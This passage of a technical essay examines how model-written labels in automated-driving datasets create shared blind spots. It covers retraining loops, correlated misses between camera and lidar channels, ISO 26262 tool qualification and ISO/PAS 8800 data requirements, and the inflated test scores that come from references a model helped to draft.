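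The starting labels can determine whether the loop helps. *GiPL* (2026) uses the loop on datasets with only a few labeled examples and describes it as a positive cycle, in which better models write better labels. When most objects start without labels, even an imperfect model fills more gaps than it creates. *Seg2Box* (2025) warns of the opposite effect in lidar data, where objects without a pseudo-label become background and the errors accumulate. It removes lidar points that belong to an object but lie in no box, so that training doesn't treat them as background. This lowers b instead of raising r, but it requires a class label for each point, which a person or a model has to produce.

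### When a student outperforms its teacher

The best case for training on model-written labels comes from Google and Waymo. In *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection*, Caine, Roelofs and colleagues (2021) trained a "teacher" on human-labeled lidar recordings, had it label many more, and trained a "student" on both. No one checked the teacher's labels. In the experiments below, the human labels covered 10% of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset. The student was always a small detector that used a single lidar frame, while the teacher had layers four times as wide and used four frames.

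| Detector | Vehicles (AP) | Pedestrians (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector, human labels only | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Student of a teacher its own size | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Larger teacher | 54.1 | 64.0 |
| Student of the larger teacher | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| Small detector, all human labels | 63.0 | 69.0 |

The student outperformed even the larger teacher, by a wide margin on vehicles. It also beat a small detector trained on half of the human labels, which scored 57.7 on vehicles. The gains extended to Kirkland, a rainier city from which the researchers used no human labels, where the pedestrian score rose from 14.5 to 27.1.

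The formula for the loop can account for this. A student trains on data from far more streets than its teacher did, which lowers a. Suppose the teacher misses 10% of objects, nobody reviews its labels, and b is 0.3. If the additional data lowers a to 0.05, the student misses 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8% of objects. So a student can improve on its teacher as long as the benefit of more data outweighs the harm from training on the teacher's omissions. Labels from a strong offline model with access to future frames could increase the benefit further.

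Caine and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for repeating the process. Each student also trained on the original human labels, so those labels continued to anchor it. When they had a student relabel the data for another student, the score rose by only about 0.2 points in the original cities and 1.0 in Kirkland. They found it hard to keep the second round from making the model worse, and judged the gain too small for the time it took.

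The benefits were also less reliable for pedestrians. With about 75,000 unlabeled recordings and all the human labels, the student's test score for vehicles rose by 5.4 points in the original cities and 6.9 in Kirkland. Its score for pedestrians rose by 1.9 points in the original cities but fell from 37.5 to 36.1 in Kirkland. The researchers suspect that training on many scenes with few or no pedestrians introduced a bias. All these scores average over easy and hard objects, so a student could score higher than its teacher and still miss more people who are mostly out of view.

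### What a quality guarantee costs

One way to avoid the loop is to keep the model's labels out of its own training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a method of this kind, inspired by commercial labeling services. The model trains only on human labels. People also label a separate random sample as validation data, which is used to estimate how often the model is wrong above each confidence threshold. The system picks the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated error below a target and auto-labels everything above it. People then label some of the remaining items, and the process repeats.

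Even a poor model can label some data well this way. In an artificial example with two classes arranged in concentric circles, no straight line could separate the classes, so any single linear model was wrong half the time. The method used the model to label only the regions where it was reliable, then retrained on what remained, and labeled nearly all points with less than 1% error.

The drawback is that the number of human validation labels sufficient for the guarantee grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. Reducing ε from 2% to 1% therefore takes about four times as many labels. The table shows results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, with a target error of 10% and up to 10,000 human labels for training. The safety margin allows for uncertainty in the estimated error.

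| Validation labels | Auto-labeled, no margin | Error | Auto-labeled, with margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 6,000 | 17% | 14.2% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 13.4% | 32% | 9.0% |

With 2,000 validation labels, the system couldn't find a safe threshold and labeled nothing. Without the safety margin, it missed its error target even with 10,000. Sorting movie reviews into positive and negative was much easier. With a 5% error target and a safety margin, 200 validation labels were enough to auto-label 68% of the reviews with an error of 2.3%.

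The guarantee covers only wrong labels among the items that the system labels. In classification, every image is an item, but in object detection, a pedestrian the model misses produces no item. A batch could therefore meet its error target even if its labels omitted every hidden pedestrian. To cover omissions, people would have to search the validation images without seeing the model's boxes, and the team would need a separate recall target.

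### Which images people should check

People can't check everything, so teams often send them the cases the model is least sure about, a form of active learning. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a detector that gives a region the probability p of being a pedestrian, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls toward 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. When the woman behind the van scores 0.15, her entropy is 0.61, so a team that also ranked low-scoring candidates might still find her. After the next model has trained on her as background, a similar person might score 0.02. The entropy would then be 0.14, the same as for a clear pedestrian with a score of 0.98, so the ranking meant to find such omissions would miss this one. If the tool discards candidates below 0.3 before ranking, she is never ranked.

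The choice of images to review also limits recovery. Suppose reviewers recover 60% of omissions in the images they see, but those images contain only half of all omissions. The overall r is then 0.3, and with a = 0.05 and b = 1 the miss rate settles at 16.7% instead of 8.3%.

Uncertainty still works for finding objects that the model partly recognizes. Kim and Moghimi's reviewers discarded, corrected or confirmed the detections in uncertain images, and misses fell by almost half. But the study didn't have a comparison group check randomly chosen images, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the selection rule.

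Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Generative Verification*, made that comparison. On COCO, detectors trained on images selected by entropy scored 28.9 and 29.9 in two successive rounds, compared with 29.2 and 30.3 for random selection. Entropy offered no advantage, though the differences are within the variation between random runs. Zhang and Gong's alternative uses a second model that receives only the contents of each detected box, without the detector's confidence, and predicts the class ten times. Images where its predictions contradict a confident detection go to people first. This raised the scores to 30.3 and 31.5. The method finds confident errors in existing boxes but, as Zhang and Gong acknowledge, can't find an object that has no box.

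Better rules for omissions use evidence from outside the detector. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) uses Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, and keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.01 as possible label errors. Ranking these boxes by Grounding DINO's own scores worked best on KITTI and Pascal VOC. A method that also compared them with the existing labels worked best on COCO and Cityscapes but did worst on KITTI, where the original and corrected labels differ most. The paper explains that this method inherits the bias of the labels it relies on. A signal that doesn't depend on the current labels is therefore a better choice for a team that suspects many omissions. In recorded drives, a gap in an object's track can also indicate a missing label.

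People can also review the strongest detections that match no label. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) started with 203 known biogas sites in overhead images. Reviewing the top detections added 149 sites in one round and 205 in the next. The average precision for sites rose from 0.52 to 0.66 and then 0.76. This method works well when the old labels are incomplete and the detector can find objects they omit, but it can't reveal objects that the detector treats as background.

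Another option is to train a model to predict where a detector fails. *LFA* (2026) does this for automated driving, using the detector's internal signals to flag frames with at least one missed object. Such a model could also choose images for review. But its training labels come from comparing detections with ground truth, so a frame in which both omit the same pedestrian is labeled error-free. The model therefore needs training frames that people have searched thoroughly without the detector's help.

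Each of these rules misses some errors, so some of the review time should go to randomly chosen images that people label without seeing any proposals. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find omissions. If 40 unlabeled pedestrians are spread over 1,000 images, a random 100 will contain about four. But the random sample reveals errors that the selection rule overlooks, and it supplies the independent human labels that keep the bias bounded in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis. It also gives the team a baseline for the rule. If 100 images chosen by the rule don't contain clearly more than four omissions, the rule isn't helping to find them.

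## Accounting for the labeling model in the safety analysis of redundant channels

Camera and lidar detectors trained on labels from the same model may both miss people like the woman behind the van. The protection the second channel still gives depends on how each detector got its labels and how often both miss the same people.

### How one model's labels reach several channels

The most direct route is a shared set of 3D boxes. A team labels each recorded scene once, then uses the boxes to train the camera detector, the lidar detector and any network that fuses the two. A labeling system can also supply more than boxes. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe auto-labeling models that output objects, lanes, traffic lights, traffic signs and free space, and note that human review is slow because the models' mistakes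 are unpredictable.

A second route runs from lidar to camera. Software finds an object in the lidar data and projects its 3D box into the image. A corner at a distance Z ahead of the camera and X to the side lands at the horizontal pixel position

x = c + f × X / Z,

where c is the center of the image and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a corner 30 meters ahead and 3 meters to the right lands 100 pixels right of center. The software does the same for the vertical positions and for the other corners, then draws a rectangle around the results.

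If the lidar pipeline finds no pedestrian, there is no box to project onto the camera image. The woman behind the van may return too few lidar points for a box even though her face is clear in the image. The camera detector then trains on her as background, and the system loses the camera's advantage over lidar in this scene.

Projection can also spread a calibration error. If the software's value for the angle between the two sensors is off by half a degree, a box 30 meters away shifts by 26 centimeters. For a pedestrian half a meter wide, that alone reduces the IoU to about 0.3. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar problem in a moving car, where a calibration fault can displace objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

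The third route is a shared teacher model that labels training data for the models in several channels. These models may use different sensors and run on different computers, but none of them gets a training signal for a person the teacher missed unless some of its labels come from another source.

The table shows which differences between channels still help after such training.

| Difference between channels | Effect on a gap in shared labels |
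|---|---|
| Type of sensor | Still helps against glare, darkness or fog, but both detectors can learn the same omission |
| Separate computers and power supplies | Still helps against hardware faults, but not against the gap |
| Network design or starting weights | Probably little help, because both networks train toward the same answer |
| Different recordings, same labeling model | Helps with random omissions, but not with a kind of object the model always misses |
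| Different labeling models or blind annotation | Helps to the extent that the omissions differ |
| A channel with no trained detector | Avoids the gap, unless engineers tuned it on the same labels |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tested some of these differences on small image classifiers. They measured the correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the networks always fail together. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks had the same design and training data. It stayed at 0.71 when the designs differed and fell to 0.58 when the networks trained on separate halves of the data.

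Showing each of five networks a 3D digit from a different angle helped more, with an average correlation of about 0.25. The task and the networks' accuracy also changed, so the viewing angle may not explain the whole difference. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ more than two views of a digit do. All the networks learned from ordinary dataset labels, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of shared label errors.

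Correlated failures aren't unique to neural networks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls them a robust result, replicated in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. It adds that the benefit of diversity also depends on whether the failures are identical. If only one channel detects a pedestrian, the car can treat the disagreement as a warning, but if both miss the pedestrian and report an empty road, their agreement looks like confirmation.

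### The probability that both channels miss

Suppose a car encounters the same mix of pedestrians as the dataset contains. Let u be the share who belong to a kind that the shared labels omit, g the rate at which each channel misses that kind, and p the rate at which it misses everyone else. If the channels fail independently within each group, both miss an ordinary pedestrian with probability p² and a pedestrian of the omitted kind with probability g². Weighting these by the size of each group gives

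probability that both miss = (1 − u)p² + u × g².

In the running example, 40 of 10,000 pedestrians have no label, so u = 0.004. With p = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the result is 0.996 × 0.0001 + 0.004 × 0.81 = 0.0033, or about 33 pedestrians in 10,000.

An engineer who measured each channel separately on complete labels would find a miss rate of (1 − u)p + u × g = 0.0136. Assuming independence and squaring this rate would give an estimate of 0.00018, or fewer than two pedestrians in 10,000. The actual figure is about 18 times as high. The second channel reduces misses by a factor of four, whereas independent channels with the same miss rate would reduce them by a factor of 74.

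The value of 0.9 for g is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| g | Both miss, per 10,000 | Estimate assuming independence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no effect) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 33.4 | 1.8 | 18 |

Like b in the retraining loop, g is high only if the omissions follow a pattern. If they are random, g will be close to p. An engineer therefore needs more than the number of missing labels to estimate how often both channels will fail.

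With g at 0.9, improving the detectors enough to halve p reduces joint misses only from 33.4 to 32.6 per 10,000. Adding a third channel trained on the same labels reduces them to 29. If the third channel were instead trained on different labels and missed only 30% of the omitted kind, about 10 would remain.

Using two labeling models can help even if each is worse than the shared one. Suppose each channel has its own labeling model, and each model's labels omit 80 people in 10,000 instead of 40. If the two sets of omissions are independent, the channels jointly miss about 3 people in 10,000. If the two sets have 40 people in common, the channels jointly miss 34, slightly more than with the better shared model. A team should therefore compare which objects the two models miss before paying for the second.

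### Measuring the shared gap

Gottschalk and colleagues express the same dependence through the correlation ρ. For two channels with equal miss rates P, they give the approximation

probability that both miss ≈ ρP + P².

The example above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. A gap covering only 0.4% of pedestrians produces it because the channels fail together on nearly everyone in that group.

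Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how dependence between channels affects the amount of testing needed. Under their most favorable assumptions, showing directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labeled frames. With two independent channels, engineers could test each separately, and 52 million frames would be enough. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises this to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as much data as the direct test. Developers therefore can't justify an assumption of independence with test statistics alone and also need to look for shared causes of error.

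Measuring g is more practical because it doesn't require proof that failures are extremely rare. Annotators label recordings blind and pick out people of the suspected kind. The team then runs both channels on these recordings and counts how often each channel misses these people and how often both do. The joint count matters because the two channels may fail together more often than g² predicts, even within this group. For instance, if only the top of a head is visible, both sensors have little to detect.

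With 35 such people and a true g near 0.9, the margin of error for g is about 10 percentage points. If they make up 0.4% of pedestrians, annotators have to search scenes with about 8,750 pedestrians to find 35. Annotators could find these people faster by looking beside parked vans, but this would inflate the estimate of u, so the team needs a random sample to estimate it. A value of g measured beside vans may also differ from g for people hidden by something else.

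A high g can have causes other than missing labels, since people who are mostly hidden are hard to detect even for a model trained on complete labels. To separate the two effects, a team can add the missing labels, retrain both channels and repeat the test. If g falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the missing labels accounted for much of the problem. If it stays at 0.9, the team should look at the sensors or the network design.

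### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers dependent failure analysis, which engineers use to look for problems such as common-cause failures. Typical causes in hardware are a shared power supply and water reaching two circuit boards.

ISO 26262 doesn't address the specific properties of machine learning, as Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) note in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. The researchers, most of them from the safety company exida, propose a way to fit machine learning into the documents the standard already requires and illustrate it with an invented lane-detection system.

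In one of their examples, a dependent failure analysis shows that someone made the second set of annotations by shifting the first by a constant offset, so the two sets look different but aren't independent. In another, a system-level analysis shows that two detectors have similar designs and the same training data, which makes them prone to failing on the same images. The suggested remedy is to replace one network with one of a different design or with another algorithm. Given the results of Gottschalk and colleagues, a different network design may not be enough if the training data stays the same.

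The example also includes a pre-labeling step, in which a network called LaneNet marks the lanes and an annotator checks and corrects them. The product then uses LaneNet alongside the Canny edge detector, a classic algorithm that finds sharp changes in brightness. Canny doesn't learn from labeled lanes, so LaneNet's omissions can't affect it through training. A second neural network trained on the corrected labels wouldn't have this advantage.

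Radlak and colleagues include shared training data and non-independent annotations in their examples of dependent failures. They don't list a shared labeling model, but these examples support including it. Whether ISO 26262 requires including it is a matter of interpretation, but an analysis that covers only the sensors and computers would overlook the cause of 32 of the 33 joint misses in the calculation above.

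In a fault tree, one method for such an analysis, the top event "both channels miss the pedestrian" requires both a camera miss and a lidar miss. If the engineers draw separate causes under each miss, the tree supports multiplying the two miss rates. Putting "this kind of pedestrian has no label" under both shows that one cause can trigger the whole event. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) calls for a rigorous argument that no common scenario in the car's operating area makes every implementation fail. To address a shared label gap, that argument must also cover how the team made the labels.

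### Is an auto-labeler a software tool?

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in the software tools that a team uses during development. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch explain the process, using the 2011 edition. For each use of a tool, engineers ask whether a failure could introduce a safety-related fault into the product, and whether it could keep such a fault from being detected. The tool has no impact only if both answers are no. If either answer is yes, they list the tool's possible failures and rate the measures that would prevent or detect them.

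According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials*, tool error detection level TD1 means high confidence of catching a tool's error, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 means anything less. The impact and detection levels together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| Could a tool failure affect safety? | Confidence in catching it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1, no qualification needed |
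| Yes | High (TD1) | TCL1, no qualification needed |
| Yes | Medium (TD2) | TCL2, qualification needed |
| Yes | Low or unknown (TD3) | TCL3, qualification needed |

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, explains that a tool's confidence level (TCL) depends on how a team uses it and that programs developed in-house also need a level. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods. Which methods are suitable depends on the product's automotive safety integrity level, a rating of how much risk reduction the product needs.

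An auto-labeler fits this scheme well. The answer to both questions is yes, because an omission in training labels can introduce a fault into a detector and an omission in test labels can hide one. Labeling training data and labeling test data are separate uses, and each needs its own evaluation. Wildmoser and colleagues apply the process even to version control and small helper programs, such as those that compress files, so it would be inconsistent to exempt a program that labels pedestrians.

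It is safer to treat each omission by a labeling model as a possible tool failure, even if the model's specification allows it, because the effect on the detector doesn't depend on the specification. If the specification allowed the model to miss 10% of partly hidden pedestrians, a developer could argue that the model was working as specified and that the misses were a known performance limit instead of a malfunction. Wildmoser and colleagues define a tool failure as an unexpected output, but also describe it as wrong output for valid input. A predictable rate of omissions fits the second description better.

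Human review can count as a detection measure, but ISO 26262 sets no percentage for a "high" (TD1) or "medium" (TD2) degree of confidence. Correction rates as low as 31% for rule errors and 39% for cancers that an AI had missed don't support TD1. A team might defend TD2 for obviously wrong classes, but TD3 is more realistic for omissions unless the team's own measurements show a high recovery rate. In the running example, when the model misses people with only a head and shoulder visible, reviewers add just 7.5% of them. If the weakest protection sets the level, the labeling model is TCL3.

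Wildmoser and colleagues give an example of a stronger check. One tool packs files into an archive, and another later compares the unpacked files with the originals. This works because the originals are available, whereas a reviewer of street images has no comparable list of pedestrians to check against.

Testing the finished detector can also count as a check on the labeling model, but only if the test labels don't share that model's omissions. A team arguing for TD2 or TD1 would therefore do better to annotate the test set blind than to add another reviewer who sees the same proposals.

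Qualifying the labeling model wouldn't remove its omissions either. A model could pass a requirement to find 90% of partly hidden people and still miss the other 10%, leaving reviewers to find them. The team should therefore include the model's measured miss rate in the joint miss calculation even if the model qualifies. A retrained version may miss different people, so the team has to repeat the measurement.

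### Performance limits and data requirements

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it concerns functions that depend on an accurate picture of the surroundings, derived from sensors and processing algorithms. Its scope includes a detector that runs as designed but can't recognize a mostly hidden person. Two detectors trained on the same incomplete labels may share this limit, so an analysis should record the situation that triggers it for both channels together.

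The 2024 document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. One chapter covers the safety analysis, verification and maintenance of datasets, and another covers confidence in the tools used to develop AI models. But ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. ISO also states that the development of AI elements outside the vehicle is out of scope, though the document can serve as a reference for such elements where no more specific guidance exists.

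An auto-labeler runs in a data center and is itself an AI model, so it falls into this gap. Its labels are easier to place because they are part of a dataset used to develop the AI in the car. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the data requirements, under which developers must analyze their datasets for insufficiencies, find the root causes, and determine whether these could violate a safety requirement. A labeling model that overlooks one kind of pedestrian is a plausible root cause, even if the team decides that the model isn't a tool.

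Abbaspour and colleagues list "independence" among the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 and explain that it means preventing information from leaking between datasets. A typical violation is splitting neighboring frames of a video between the training and test sets. Two datasets from different cities could pass this check even if the same model labeled both. The definition also mentions data collection methods, so an assessor could argue that a shared labeling model is a violation, but Abbaspour and colleagues don't give such an example.

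Their sample tests can also pass a dataset that has omissions. One requirement is at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset with 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations, but a photograph counts as annotated even if only eleven of its twelve pedestrians are labeled. Another requirement accepts pedestrian samples only if no more than 70% of the body is hidden. The woman behind the van would probably exceed that limit, so a dataset could meet the requirement without any examples like her.

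Hawkins applies the document to a traffic-sign detector whose labels people draw mostly by hand. Trained annotators label partly hidden signs, and checkers review a sample of the boxes for accuracy. People outside the development team create the verification data. But if both groups started from the same labeling model's proposals, signs that the model missed could be missing from both datasets. A team that adapts this example to model-assisted labeling should therefore also get the two datasets' labels from separate sources, and have checkers search whole images instead of only sampling existing boxes.

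### A shared model at Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator for training and testing the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates its driving, all built on the Waymo Foundation Model. Engineers adapt this model into a large teacher model for each function, then train smaller student models to imitate the teachers. One component of the foundation model combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other signals. Another uses camera data to interpret unusual scenes.

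The car also has a separate layer that checks the paths the Driver proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and explains that it tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. According to the post, the Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework". It also describes a cycle in which auto-labelers categorize selected driving data before engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation. Waymo (2026) has also introduced a generative model that produces both camera and lidar images for simulated drives.

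These accounts show that the functions share a foundation, but not that they share a blind spot. Waymo doesn't say in the two longer posts which labels trained each function, or whether the validation layer has its own source of detections. It does say that the foundation model's list of objects supports safety validation in the car. An assessor would want to know whether the validation layer can stop the car for a pedestrian who isn't on that list.

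On the other hand, Waymo argues that fewer, larger models make better use of its data, and a better shared model could leave a smaller gap. If u fell from 0.004 to 0.0004 in the calculation above, joint misses would drop from 33 to about 4 per 10,000, even with g still at 0.9. The company reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles and, in the 2025 post, less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These results reflect the whole system, so they can't be used to confirm or rule out a particular dependence between its parts.

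### Evidence an assessor can request

An assessor doesn't need to inspect every image to find out whether a developer has considered the labeling model. Most of the following evidence should already exist or be possible to produce from existing records, apart from the blind labels:

- **The origin of each channel's labels.** For training and test data separately, the record should identify the labeling model and its version, the score threshold, the sensors it used, and whether a person reviewed the result.
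- **A map of shared sources.** It should trace every channel back to its labels, teacher models, labeling policy and calibration data. A source that appears under two channels needs an explanation.
- **The dependent failure analysis.** It should name the labeling model as a possible common cause and give the reasons for accepting the risk or the steps taken to reduce it.
- **The tool evaluation.** It should treat training and test labels as separate uses, list omissions as a possible failure, and support each detection level with measured review results.
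- **Joint misses by kind of object.** The developer should count them on blind labels and report how many objects of each kind the test included. An average over all pedestrians can hide the gap.
- **Estimates of u and g.** These should come with margins of error and a description of how annotators found the objects. If the developer has no estimate, the assessor can ask for the joint miss rate at several values of g.
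- **A retraining comparison.** If both channels miss the same kind of object, the developer should show what happens after annotators add the missing labels.
- **A rule for updates.** It should specify which of these results the developer must measure again when the labeling model, its threshold or the labeling policy changes.

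## Testing models against labels a model helped to write

A test can count a pedestrian as missed only if that pedestrian has a label. In the running example, 40 of the 10,000 pedestrians have none. Suppose a team tests two new detectors against these labels. Both models miss the same 100 labeled pedestrians. Model A also misses the 40 unlabeled ones, while Model B finds them. Neither model draws a box where there is no pedestrian.

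| | A, measured | A, true | B, measured | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 9,860 | 9,860 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Missed pedestrians | 100 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Recall | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| F1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Both models have a measured recall of 99.0%, so A's 40 extra misses don't show up in the test. B's 40 correct detections count as false alarms and lower its precision. The test therefore reverses the models' order on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A team that picks the model with the higher score picks the one that misses more people. If the team also uses this test to choose thresholds and training settings, it will keep favoring models that miss the same kinds of people the labeling model missed.

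Splitting the results by visibility wouldn't show that all 40 of B's false alarms fell on partly hidden people. The team can calculate recall for partly hidden pedestrians because their labels record that they are hidden, but a false alarm has no label and therefore no recorded visibility.

Let q again be the share of real objects without a label. Let R be the recall on labeled objects, and s the share of the unlabeled objects that the tested model finds. Then

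true recall = (1 − q)R + qs,

so the measured value R is too high by q(R − s). For model A, s is 0 and the error is 0.004 × 0.99, or 0.4 percentage points. The error can never exceed q, which is reassuring for pedestrians as a whole but not for every group. Of the 100 people with only a head and shoulder visible, 37 had no label. A model that found the other 63 and none of the 37 would have a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 63%. Adding more test data labeled in the same way would narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

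Since q is the same for every model in the test, differences in the error come mainly from s. A model that resembles the labeling model tends to miss the same objects, which makes s low and the measured recall too high. It also tends to repeat the labeling model's wrong classes and badly placed boxes, and gets credit for them.

### Two parsers and three references

The clearest experiment on this effect is in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which studied parsers, programs that identify, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on and the role it plays, such as subject or object. The experiment used 360 sentences, about 7,000 words in total, from essays by learners of English.

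Five MIT students did the annotation, after two months of training and several months of practice. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned them five roles. One student annotated the sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result, which produced a human-made reference. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The fifth later judged the three versions. Reviewers didn't know whether a draft came from a person or a program. They had to delete a mark on each line to approve it, so accepting a draft took a deliberate action.

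The table gives the share of words for which each parser matched the reference on both the dependency and the role.

| Reference | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers practically tie on the human-made reference, but Turbo leads by 4.3 points on the reference it drafted, and RBG leads by 3.5 points on its own. Turbo's apparent error rate drops from 17.7% to 10.8% without any change to the parser. The reviewers were experienced and had to approve each line, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain these gains.

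Each parser also scored higher on the reference drafted by its competitor than on the human-made one, Turbo by 2.1 points and RBG by 2.8. The parsers use different algorithms, but both were trained on the same collection of annotated web text, and their outputs matched on 87% of the words. If the reviewer leaves one of Turbo's errors in the reference, the same error by RBG counts as correct.

A carmaker might treat a supplier's model as neutral and have it draft the test labels so that the carmaker's own detector has no advantage. That would remove the larger of the two effects, but the detector could still score higher wherever it makes the same mistakes as the supplier's model. Labels drafted from lidar can raise a camera detector's score in the same way.

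Higher scores could also mean that the parsers' drafts had led people to better answers. To test this, the fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources. The judges preferred the human-made reference to the Turbo-based one in 62 to 64% of cases, depending on the type of annotation. They preferred it to the RBG-based one in 57 to 61% of cases, though the 57% figure, for parts of speech, wasn't statistically significant. The judges belonged to the same small group as the annotators, so shared habits may have contributed to this preference.

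The preference for human-made answers was weaker where the two parsers agreed. Judges preferred the human-made answer 74 to 85% of the time when only one parser had given the answer that a reviewer approved. When both parsers had given it, the preference fell to 52% for parts of speech and for roles, and to 58% for dependencies, where alone it remained significant. Some of the points that each parser gained on the other's reference may therefore reflect answers as defensible as the human ones.

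Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch. This suits grammatical annotation because every word gets a label that a reviewer can check. In object detection, the same method wouldn't reveal a pedestrian whom all the detectors miss, because there would be no label to review.

### Labels that nobody reviewed

The inflation can be larger when no one corrects the model's labels. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) examined CSpineSeg, a public collection of 1,255 MRI scans of the neck. The task is to mark every point in the scan that belongs to a vertebra or a disc. Experts labeled about 40% of the scans. The dataset's creators trained a model on expert labels and used it to label the rest, without human review.

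Each scan in the collection has only one kind of label, so Juni and colleagues had to create the other kind. They trained one model on expert labels alone and used it to label 76 test scans that already had expert labels. They then trained a second model on a mixture of expert and model-made labels, as a typical user of the dataset would, and scored its output on the 76 scans twice, once against each kind of label. They used the Dice score, which is twice the volume two markings share divided by the sum of their volumes.

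| | Against expert labels | Against model-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Standard deviation between scans | 0.058 | 0.014 |

The predictions were identical in both columns. When they were scored against the model-made labels, the average shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.103 to 0.027, and the spread between scans also fell by about three quarters.

Juni and colleagues attribute both changes to the shared training data. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so their outputs were more like each other than like the experts' labels. They also had the same design. On a difficult scan, both are likely to draw a vertebra's edge in the same wrong place. That error lowers the scan's score when the reference label comes from an expert, but not when it comes from a similar model that made the same error. The hard scans then score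 almost as well as the easy ones, so the spread of scores shrinks.

The narrower spread changed one of the study's conclusions. The researchers ran 63 tests for differences in accuracy by sex, race and age. None was significant against the expert labels, but 11 were significant against the model-made labels, all for age, even though the gap between the best and worst age groups had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6. Juni and colleagues attribute the new significance to the reduced noise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap shrank about as much as the standard deviation did. Their advice to report the size of a difference along with its significance is sound either way.

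The evidence is limited to 76 scans, a single hospital and one network design. The original labeling model wasn't available, so the researchers reconstructed it, and their version may resemble the tested model more closely than the original did. Another result suggests that the reconstruction was realistic. On the full test set of 228 scans, 152 of which had the dataset's own model-made labels, the tested model averaged 0.947. If the 76 expert-labeled scans averaged 0.897, the other 152 must have averaged about 0.972, almost the same as with the reconstructed labels. This is only a rough check, because the two averages come from different scans.

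In a related experiment, Cook and Klawa (2025, *The Achilles' Heel of AI*) put the same artificial, systematic errors into a training set and a validation set. Models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. The paper gives few details of its method, and one of its two authors works for a labeling company, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### When five people review every suggestion

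In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether having several reviewers per item solves the problem. They used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Crowdworkers chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, or by Llama 3.1.

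Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. When people saw the proposals, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them, so taking a majority vote offered little protection against the influence of the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the resulting labels as ground truth and scored the models on them.

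| Reference | GPT-4 (F1) | Llama 3.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| People working unaided | 0.47 | 0.44 |
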